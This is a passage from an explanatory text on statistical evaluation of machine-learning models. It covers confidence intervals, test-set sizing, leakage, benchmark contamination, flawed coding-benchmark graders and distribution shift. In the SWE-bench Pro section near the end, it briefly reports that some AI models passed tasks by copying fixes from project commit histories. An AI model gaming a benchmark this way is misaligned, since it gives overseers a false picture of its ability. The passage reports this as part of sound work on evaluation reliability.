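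In Anglin's worked example, a classifier finds 264 of the 300 relevant texts in a collection of 2,000, or 88%. The Wald interval runs from 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval from 83.8% to 91.2%, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters more with only 30 relevant texts, where the Wald interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval from 71.9% to 95.5%. The sample size in these formulas is the number of relevant texts, because the other 1,700 give no information about how many relevant ones the classifier misses. Likewise, only images that contain a sign count towards the sign detector's miss rate.

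For the road-scene classifier, the Wilson interval on test error is 4.1% to 6.0%. Its 2% training error is an exact count over the 10,000 training scenes. A Wilson interval around that figure would be misleading because the model was fitted to those scenes, and the interval accounts for sampling but not for that bias. Training error can change when developers retrain from a different random starting point, so if they are able to do several runs, they should report the range for both errors. For this model, the uncertainty in the gap comes from the test set, and the gap is between about 2.1 and 4.0 percentage points.

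Intervals matter most for subgroups, because subgroups are small. If 1% of road scenes contain a child stepping out between parked cars, a random test set of 2,000 has about 20 of them. A model that gets 2 of the 20 wrong has an interval of 3% to 30%, and one that gets 10 wrong has an interval of 30% to 70%. This test can barely distinguish a model that fails one child in ten from one that fails one in two. Measuring a 10% error rate to within 3 points takes about 380 such scenes, or 38,000 scenes collected at random. It takes less work to seek out these scenes, report their error separately, and weight them at their true 1% when calculating overall error. Developers who report many subgroups should also expect a few misleading results, since about one in twenty 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance.

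### Working out the size of the test set

Pai sizes the test set with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits the probability that the error on a sample strays far from the expected error. For a model fixed in advance and n independent examples from the same distribution,

P(|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²),

where ε is the tolerance, the largest difference that the developer will accept.

The proof starts by scoring each test example 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The total number of mistakes averages n × R(h). The next step is to multiply the excess of the actual total over this average by a positive number s, and raise e to that power. The result is never negative, so the probability that it exceeds any positive threshold is at most its average divided by the threshold. If the probability were higher, the large values alone would push the average above its actual value.

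Because the examples are independent, the average of this exponential is the product of n averages, one for each example. Each of these is at most exp(s²/8), whatever the error rate, because every score lies between 0 and 1. The probability that the observed error exceeds the expected error by more than ε is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snε). This bound is lowest when s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for an observed error that is too low, and adding the two bounds produces the factor of 2.

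Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai's tolerance is 0.012, half the difference between the 0.10 allowed in the test and the limit of 0.124. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives 26,393 images. If a detector misses 10% of that many independent images, the developer can be 99.9% confident that its expected error is below 11.2%. Pai chose δ in proportion to the safety objective, but the objective limits how often the system misses a sign, while δ is the probability of drawing a misleading test set, and no calculation in the paper connects them.

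The usual alternative is the *normal approximation*, which treats the observed error rate as if it followed a bell curve:

n ≈ z² × p(1 − p) / ε².

For δ = 0.001, z is 3.29, and an observed error of 0.10 gives about 6,800 images, roughly a quarter of Hoeffding's figure. Hoeffding's figure is larger mostly because his inequality has to hold for every error rate, including 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. This accounts for a factor of 2.8, and the looseness of the inequality accounts for a further factor of 1.4.

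The larger sample gives a guarantee that holds at any sample size and error rate, so a developer can fix the number of images before knowing how good the detector is. The normal approximation has no such guarantee and can be badly off when mistakes are few. But a detector with a 10% error rate would make about 680 mistakes on 6,800 images, enough for the approximation to work well, so the extra 19,600 images add little here. The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which uses the exact binomial distribution, also has guaranteed coverage and would need fewer than 8,000 images. Pai acknowledges that Hoeffding's figure is a pessimistic worst case and suggests the normal approximation as one way to reduce it.

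The two formulas differ much more when failures are rare. With the same δ, measuring a rate of 2 missed signs in 10,000 approaches to within 1 in 10,000 takes about 380 million approaches by Hoeffding's formula and about 220,000 by the normal approximation. In both formulas, halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample size.

### Why 26,393 video frames are not enough

The detector receives ten images a second, so an aircraft parked in front of a no-entry sign would record 26,393 images of it in 44 minutes. They would all show the same sign from the same place, so they would be about as useful as one image for estimating the detector's error at other signs.

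Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of examples in each group and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*. It is 0 if examples in the same group are no more alike than examples in different groups, and 1 if the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. At 12 images per approach, 26,393 images come from about 2,200 approaches. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 6.5 and the images are worth about 4,100 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth only 2,200.

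To keep Hoeffding's guarantee without knowing ρ, the developer has to count approaches instead of images. The share of misses in one approach is between 0 and 1, so the proof still works, and the test needs 26,393 approaches. Using all 12 images from each approach instead of one does not reduce that number. The approaches must also be independent of each other, and they will not be if most of them are to the same few signs at one airport.

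Qiu measured how large the effect can be for language models. When each of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems came from a different template, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to the next. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, with ten variants of each, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The intraclass correlation was about 0.74, so another variant of the same template added little information. These figures come from one small, 1.5-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might be more or less consistent.

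On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, the correlation was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks concentrated in two repositories were only about as informative as 26 randomly chosen tasks. Since the correlation differs so much between datasets, developers have to estimate it for their own data.

### Error bars for language-model evaluations

Language-model developers often publish benchmark scores without confidence intervals. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a larger imaginary set of questions. The score then has a *standard error*, an estimate of how much it would vary between samples, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Miller recommends printing the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

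Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for questions that come in groups. These add a term for how strongly the scores within each group vary together. They raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each. The standard error hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test.

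Randomness in a model's answers adds further variation to its score, which testers can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making the model less random just for the test, since this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

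When developers compare two models on the same questions, for instance to check that an update has not made a system worse, Miller advises calculating the difference question by question. Both models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the variation cancels out. Even then, small benchmarks often can't show which model is better. In a hypothetical comparison on 164 programming problems, one model scores 3.1 points below the other, with a confidence interval from 7.2 points below to 1.0 above.

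Miller's intervals rely on the *central limit theorem*, the result that averages of many independent values approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this approximation. They simulated evaluations with known true scores and found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They call this "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points. Their argument is more persuasive for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never make a mistake, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The standard formula is therefore least reliable for safety evaluations, which often have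 few questions and few failures, and in which overconfidence is most harmful.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a *Bayesian* one, which starts by assuming that every error rate is equally likely and updates that assumption with the results. They agree that the standard method works with thousands of examples, so their advice mostly adds to Miller's. They differ from Miller on *bootstrapping*, in which testers estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from their own results. Miller considers it unnecessary in most cases, while Bowyer and colleagues find that it gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks.

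Uncertainty is even harder to estimate on small benchmarks made of related questions. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors also failed when there was little data, and only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every sample size. Qiu found that an ordinary 95% interval contained the true average score about half the time when 100 problems came from ten templates. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. When all 40 programming tasks came from one repository, resampling repositories failed every time, because data from one source cannot show how much sources differ. That information has to come from elsewhere. Widening the ordinary interval using a correlation estimated from other questions or earlier models made it contain the true score 93% to 98% of the time, but this correction fell short for a score that gave the model 16 attempts at each problem.

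### Reading the two errors together

Training error and test error together help developers decide what to fix. The following results come from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* and cover several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Inception is a network designed for images, and the plain network has three layers and no image-specific design.

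| Network and labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Inception, with random cropping and a penalty on large weights | 0% | 11.0% |
| Inception, with neither | 0% | 14.3% |
| Plain network, with neither | 0% | 47.6% |
| Inception, random labels | 0% | 90.2% |

A high training error means the model cannot reproduce even the answers it was shown. It may be too simple, or the developers may have stopped training too early. The inputs may also lack the necessary information, or the labels may contradict one another. More data of the same kind will probably not help. Comparing the model with a skilled person on the same inputs can show whether a lower error is achievable.

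A low training error with a large gap, as in the plain network, means the model has fitted its training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. More training data or a design better suited to the task usually helps. Random cropping and the weight penalty, both forms of *regularisation*, lowered Inception's test error by about three points. Before trying any of these, developers should check that the training and test sets came from the same source, because a difference between them also widens the gap.

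When both errors are low, the model has probably learned something that applies to new examples from that source. But both errors can also be low because the same patients appear in the training and test sets, so how much to trust the result depends on how the data was split.

The gap between training error and test error is useful for diagnosis, but the safety requirement applies to the test error. A model with 0% training error and 6% test error is therefore better than one with 5% and 8%, even though the first model has the larger gap.

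### Random labels and double descent

Textbooks used to warn that a model with zero training error had fitted the noise in its data and would generalise poorly. The bottom row of the table comes from an experiment that made the success of such models look puzzling. The researchers replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "lorry", and trained the networks with unchanged settings. The networks still reached zero training error, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Their test error was about 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a network learned random labels for a million images in a thousand categories with 95% accuracy. Networks could also fit images of pure noise.

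The experiment ruled out the simplest explanation of why neural networks generalise, which is that they can represent only simple patterns. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' account, a network limited in this way would have had a high training error on random labels, because random labels contain no simple pattern. The same network, trained the same way, can memorise noise or learn to recognise frogs, depending on its labels. The standard forms of regularisation could not explain the difference either, since Inception still classified about 86% of test images correctly without them.

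In a related puzzle called *double descent*, a model's test error may fall as developers add parameters, then rise as the model starts to fit noise, and then fall again once it has more than enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly. A 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues made the effect widely known, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it to work by physicists in 1989.

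The current explanation for both is that a model can be capable of fitting any data and still favour simple fits. Wilson illustrates this with a polynomial of order 150, trained with heavier penalties on the higher powers. It uses mostly the low powers to fit points on a smooth curve, and predicts well, but it can also fit pure noise exactly by using the high powers. Gaussian processes, an older statistical method, reproduce neural networks' results on partly random labels.

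The same idea explains the second descent. When a model has just enough parameters to fit its training data, very few parameter settings fit it perfectly, and noise in the data can force those settings to extreme values. With many more parameters, many settings fit perfectly, and training tends to find one of the simpler ones.

Researchers disagree about how much this leaves unexplained. Wilson argues that the behaviour was never mysterious, but concedes that it is still an open question why larger networks favour simpler solutions. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that researchers understand about 95% of double descent, but treats when fitting noise does harm as largely unsolved beyond simple models. In practice, developers cannot reliably predict test error from zero training error or the number of parameters.

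### Bounds calculated from training data

Theorists have long tried to limit a model's expected error without a test set. Kaindl and Kramer, who hoped to use such limits in safety verification, give the typical form: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the family,

expected error ≤ training error + a term for the complexity of the family, the data and δ.

The complexity term is needed because the algorithm chose the model after seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality covers one model fixed in advance. If the algorithm chooses among M models, some of them may have a low training error by luck, and covering all of them at once adds ln M to the formula:

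expected error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Pai suggests that the formula behind the 26,393 images can also set the size of the training set. But the formula has no term for this choice, and it is valid only for data that was not used to produce the model.

For families with infinitely many models, theorists replace ln M with another measure of flexibility. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of examples that models in the family can label in every possible way. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the family can fit random labels. Large networks fit random labels almost perfectly, so these measures are close to their maximum and the resulting bound on error is *vacuous*, meaning 100% or more. The Inception network in the table has about 1.65 million parameters. If each takes 32 bits and there are 50,000 training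 images, the simple formula limits the expected error to about 1,900%.

In *PAC-Bayes* bounds and the closely related *compression* bounds, the theorist gives each possible model a weight, called a *prior*, before seeing the data. The weight is usually larger for simpler models. The term ln M, which treats all models alike, becomes ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight of the model that training produced. A model that compresses to a small file can have a large weight, even if it belongs to an enormous family. PAC-Bayes bounds can reduce the penalty further by covering a collection of similar models instead of one exact setting of the parameters.

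With the basic formula, 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a model must compress to under 180 bytes to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points. More refined bounds are much tighter. Wilson, who helped develop several of them, cites one that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, at 95% confidence. That is a considerable achievement for theory, but a test is still far more informative. With 10,000 held-out images and an observed error of 10%, the 95% interval extends only about 0.6 points either way.

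Researchers have since extended compression bounds to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. The method required such extreme compression that the compressed models wrote poor text, and the bounds became vacuous for larger models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) based its bounds on the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training set, which is far larger than the number of documents. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the paper used *martingales*, a mathematical tool for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. The larger count allowed milder compression and gave non-vacuous bounds for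 models with up to 70 billion parameters (LLaMA2-70B).

These bounds are evidence that language models learn regularities in text beyond the passages they memorise. They apply to next-token prediction, so they put no limit on how often a model gives false medical advice or helps with a crime. "Non-vacuous" means only that a bound is better than guessing. A developer who needs an upper bound on error for a hazard analysis can get a much tighter one from a held-out test set and a Clopper–Pearson interval.

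All these bounds, like the test-set intervals, assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the sample. Kaindl and Kramer point out that their own procedure could violate this assumption, because deliberately adding unusual cases to the training data changes its distribution. They suggest that a car might need one model for a Californian highway and another for an old Italian city, with a separate layer to recognise which applies. The assumption matters for the sign detector that misses 1% of signs by day and 9% by night. A test on 26,393 independent daytime images would establish the daytime rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, but would put no limit on the night-time rate.

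## Checking that the test score can be trusted

A test on daytime images can give the wrong error rate even for daytime images. The training data may have included the test answers, the developers may have picked the version of the model that happened to suit the test images, or the test labels may be wrong. A confidence interval doesn't account for any of these problems.

### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when information about the test answers reaches the model or its designers before the test. In the simplest case, a test example also appears in the training set. Suppose a tenth of the test images are copies of training images, and the model gets all the copies right but is wrong on 8% of new images. Its test error is then 0.9 × 8%, or 7.2%, rather than 8%. A few duplicates do little harm, because they lower the measured error at most in proportion to their share of the test set. But developers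 sometimes create many by accident when they copy examples of a rare class to balance the data before splitting it into training and test sets.

An input that depends on the outcome can do much more damage. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) mentions a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Doctors normally prescribe those drugs after the diagnosis, so the prescription reveals the diagnosis. A new patient without a diagnosis has no prescription either, so the model loses its most useful input. With an input like this, a model can score well on the test and still have almost any error rate on new cases.

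Leakage through preprocessing is harder to spot. Researchers often fill gaps in their data with estimates (*imputation*) or keep only the inputs that best match the outcome. If they do this before splitting the data, the test examples affect the model. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs for each of 20 patients, and none of the inputs predicts the outcome better than a coin toss. By luck, about one of them will match the outcome in at least 17 patients. If the researcher selects that input using all 20 patients and then tests it on some of them, it will appear to be about 85% accurate instead of 50%.

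Kapoor and Narayanan collected 20 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together had found errors in 329 papers. Every review reported leakage. The reviews were not a representative sample of science, so the total can't be used to estimate how common these errors are. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the total as a lower bound, since most reviewers had read the papers without checking the code.

They then examined research on predicting civil war, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found 12 papers with a training and test split and complete code and data. Four of these claimed an advantage for complex models, and the same four were the only ones with leakage. Three had faulty imputation, and the other used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. Correcting the errors removed the advantage in three papers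 and almost removed it in the fourth. In that paper, the complex model's lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case of war a higher score than a randomly chosen case of peace.

Signs of leakage include a suspiciously good score, a model that relies mostly on a single input, and an error that jumps when developers split the data again by patient or by date. But readers could not have found any of the four civil-war errors from the text of the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want researchers to fill in a "model info sheet", with written arguments that the test data stayed separate, that every input is legitimate, and that the test set comes from the population the claim is about. They concede that nobody can verify a sheet without the code and data.

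The last of those arguments covers more than leakage in the usual sense, where test answers reach the model. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when researchers exclude borderline cases of autism from a test of diagnosis. Excluding those cases makes the test easier than the real task, which is a kind of distribution shift.

### Choosing the best of many models

Developers who split their data perfectly can still spoil a test set by using it too often. Suppose 100 versions of the road-scene classifier all have an expected error of 5%, and the developers score each one on the same 2,000 test scenes. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of them will have a test error of about 3.8%, but its expected error on new scenes will still be 5%. The usual 95% interval around 3.8% runs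 from 3.0% to 4.7%, which excludes the true value. The best of 1,000 versions would have a test error of about 3.5%.

A larger test set reduces the bias. With 20,000 scenes, the best of 100 versions would score about 4.6%. Developers can also allow for picking the best version when they decide how large the test set should be. Extending Hoeffding's inequality to cover 100 sign detectors would raise Pai's requirement from 26,393 images to about 42,400. But the calculation is valid only if the developers fix the candidates in advance. If they look at each score before designing the next version, the calculation has to cover every version they might have built had the scores been different, which may be an enormous number.

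### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so these test sets were obvious places to look for this bias. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images. The original images came from Tiny Images, a larger collection sorted by keyword. The team traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword, then chose unused pictures with the same proportion of each keyword. These proportions were hard to guess, since the most common keyword among the aeroplanes was "stealth bomber". One researcher selected candidates using the original labelling instructions, and another reviewed them. The team removed near-copies of existing images and ran no classifiers until the set was complete.

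All 30 classifiers did worse on the new images. Several widely used networks fell from about 93% accuracy to 85%, so their error roughly doubled. Retuning the networks' settings recovered only about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

The following year, Recht and colleagues tested more CIFAR-10 models and ran the same kind of test on ImageNet, using 10,000 new photographs. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the original source, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check the labels. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

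| Model | Error on original test | Error on new test | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 1.6% | 4.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 23 → 24 |
| ImageNet, best model | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 33.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 64 → 64 |

The models with the best original scores tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. If overfitting to the old test images had caused the drops, later models should have lost more accuracy, since they came after more rounds of tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that classifiers are sensitive to small, natural differences in how people select images. They could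 not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

They also had direct evidence that the way images are selected affects accuracy. They measured each ImageNet candidate's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked it as belonging to its class. Their main test set matched the selection frequencies of the original images, and average accuracy on it was 12 points lower than on the original test. When they took only the most frequently selected images from the same pool, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test.

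Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With only about ten workers per image, the measured selection frequency was a noisy estimate of the true one. They compare the problem to matching fair coins to coins that always land heads. If someone tosses every fair coin ten times, about one in a thousand will land heads every time. Those coins match the rigged ones in the first ten tosses, but they will land heads only half the time after that. Likewise, most of the Flickr candidates were less clear than ImageNet's images, so a high measured frequency was often due to chance.

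Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers and measured an average selection frequency of 85% for the original images and 81% for the new ones. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues attributed about 8 points of the 11.7-point drop to the difference in selection frequency. The remaining 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) could come from overfitting or from other differences between the images.

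This correction supports the view that harder images caused most of the ImageNet drop. But it weakens the claim that classifiers are very sensitive to *small* differences, because the images differed by more than Recht and colleagues realised. The correction does not apply to the CIFAR-10 drop, because they did not use selection frequencies to build that test set.

The stable rankings help researchers judge which design is better. They are less useful for safety, where the requirement is usually a limit on the error itself. With a limit of 10%, ResNet-110 would pass on the old CIFAR-10 images and fail on the new ones.

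### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides a cleaner way to measure overfitting to a test set. It normally splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public score after every submission but don't see their private score until the competition ends. Because both parts come from the same source, a consistent gap between the two scores suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the scores in 120 competitions and found little sign of it. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy, although some competitions had received tens of thousands of submissions.

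Of the 34 competitions scored on accuracy, five had unusually large gaps. One did not have a properly random split. Three had a public or private test set of only 90, 100 or 209 examples, and the fifth had about 4,000 examples from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting, though they say a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence.

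The bias is probably smaller than in the calculation with 100 classifiers because real models tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred similar models have far fewer than a hundred separate chances to be lucky. Kaggle's competitors also know that the private score decides the winner, which gives them a reason to distrust a lucky public score. These results are less reassuring for a safety team with 20 recordings of children stepping out between parked cars, because its test set is even smaller than those in the exceptional competitions.

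### Contamination in language models

Language-model developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where many tests and their answers are freely available. *Contamination* occurs when test items leak into this training data. Items can leak through a copy of the test, a discussion of its answers, or a dataset built from the test.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports one such accident in the training data for Soofi S. The developers' software selected data by the name of each split without checking what the split was for, so it included the evaluation questions of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, which were labelled "train". The questions entered the training data as paraphrases, heavily diluted with other text. The developers were monitoring benchmark scores but didn't notice the problem, because the GPQA score rose slowly,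 as it would have if the model had really been improving.

Contamination appears to be common. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites earlier studies that flagged over 16% of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as contaminated for Llama 2, and over 90% of some benchmarks for GPT-3. These percentages don't measure how much contamination raised the scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which have had only the first stage of training, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving the models no credit for those items substantially lowered some scores and changed the ranking. This adjustment may be too harsh, since a model that has memorised an answer might also have been able to work it out.

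Testers without access to the training data can look for contamination in several ways:

- *Recall.* They give the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model reproduced details of the original fix or the exact problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving only a task's identification number.
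- *Guessing a hidden part.* They remove something that a reader could not work out from the question, such as one of the wrong options. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that three frontier models guessed correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. Some of the new problems may have followed a pattern that helped the models guess, so a correct guess does not prove contamination.
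- *Paraphrase.* They reword the questions and look for a drop in the score, a method that *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports for a range of open models. This method may miss a case like Soofi S, in which the model had trained on paraphrases.
- *Fresh equivalents.* They write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) is an early example. It used GSM1k, a set of new problems modelled on the public benchmark GSM8K.

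Comparing scores on public and fresh questions comes closest to measuring how much contamination has changed the public score. Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 public problems right and 84% of 1,000 fresh ones. The 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 9 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the fresh problems might be harder, as the new ImageNet images were. Testers can check this by giving both sets to people, or to a model whose training data predates the public test. If the two sets prove equally hard for them, the first model's drop probably comes from its exposure to the public set.

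### Wrong labels and faulty graders

Leakage, reuse and contamination usually make a model's error look too low, but wrong test labels can make it look too high. Suppose a two-class model has a true error of 1%, and 3% of the test labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The measured error is 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 99%, or about 3.9%, and three-quarters of the recorded mistakes are errors in the labels. If the training labels contain the same errors, the model may learn to repeat them and be marked correct for wrong answers, which makes its error look too low. If a system must be wrong on fewer than one in a thousand inputs, even 1% of labels being wrong makes the raw score too inaccurate to show whether it meets that requirement.

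Programming benchmarks have a similar problem because their "labels" are software tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix a fault in a real program from a description, and an automatic grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI judged at least 59.4% of the tasks to be seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the description did not mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description had left out.

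Those flawed tasks make up about 82 of the full 500. A model that had never seen the answers and could solve none of them would score at most about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Flaws in the test could therefore have caused most of the apparent remaining error. Contamination, meanwhile, was raising scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not specify. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

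OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later retracted that recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. They found overly strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions, and tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. They considered this last fault the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

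Not counting tasks whose main fault was a lax test, 23% to 25% of the benchmark had faults that could make a correct solution fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set and estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. The two audits therefore agree more closely than their headline figures suggest.

If all the tasks in that 23% to 25% had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 77%. But the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so models must have been passing some of them. They may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the original fix or copied it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied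 solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Some faults lower the score and others raise it, so adding back the 30% of tasks that are broken would not correct it.

### The order of the checks

Developers should look for leakage first, because a leaking input means retraining the model, which would waste any work already done on the later checks.

| Check | If it fails, the reported error is probably | Repair |
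|---|---|---|
| 1. Search for copies, and for patients, sites or drives that appear in both training and test sets | Too low | Remove them from the test set and score the model again |
| 2. Ask when each input becomes available and which data each preprocessing step used | Too low, possibly by a lot | Correct the fault, retrain and test again |
| 3. Count how many versions anyone has scored on the test set | Too low, especially on a small test | Test the chosen version once on new data |
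| 4. For a language model, probe for recall and compare the score with one on fresh questions | Too low | Report the score on the fresh questions |
| 5. Have people review a sample of the answers marked right and the answers marked wrong | Too low or too high | Correct the labels or the grader and score again |

The last check has to include answers marked right, because reviewing only answers marked wrong can lower the measured error but never raise it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 had often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions among the tasks that o3 always passed.

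When developers cannot repair a fault that makes the error look too low, they can still use the measured error as a rough lower bound on the true error. If the sign detector misses 15% of images in a test with leakage, its true error is almost certainly above the 12.4% limit. If it misses 6%, the developers do not know whether it meets the limit.

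## Higher error when the inputs change

A sound test measures a model's error on inputs like those in the test. The road-scene classifier was wrong on 5% of its test scenes and 13% of scenes on the road. If the test had no leakage and its labels were correct, the 8-point gap must come from a difference between the test scenes and those on the road. There are several kinds of difference that need different repairs.

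### What can change

Write P for the distribution behind the training and test data, and Q for the distribution of the inputs in use. Either one can be split into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y).

P(x) is the probability of an input, and P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input. P(y) is the probability of a label, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label. A *distribution shift* is any difference between P and Q, and researchers classify shifts by which of these probabilities changes.

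In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not:

Q(x) ≠ P(x), Q(y | x) = P(y | x).

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input. If an airline starts flying more at night, the sign detector that misses 1% of signs by day and 9% by night faces covariate shift. Mohseni and colleagues list weather, lighting and seasons as causes, along with subtler ones such as heavier image compression. Error rises under covariate shift only because the model was already worse on some inputs, or had never seen them, and those inputs have become more common.

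*Label shift* changes how common each label is, while the inputs that go with each label stay the same:

Q(y) ≠ P(y), Q(x | y) = P(x | y).

Mohseni and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer and is then used in winter, when pneumonia is more common. Suppose it misses 20% of pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients. If 2% of patients have pneumonia in summer, its error is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 5%, or 5.3%. If 20% have it in winter, the error is 8%, although the model's error rates on sick and healthy patients haven't changed. Its alarms are nevertheless more reliable in winter, when about 80% of them are correct, compared with 25% in summer.

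Label shift is unusually easy to correct when the model gives probabilities and the developer knows how common the disease now is. The developer multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old. An X-ray correctly given a 10% probability of pneumonia in summer should get about 58% in winter. The correction relies on winter pneumonia looking like summer pneumonia, which it may not if different infections cause it.

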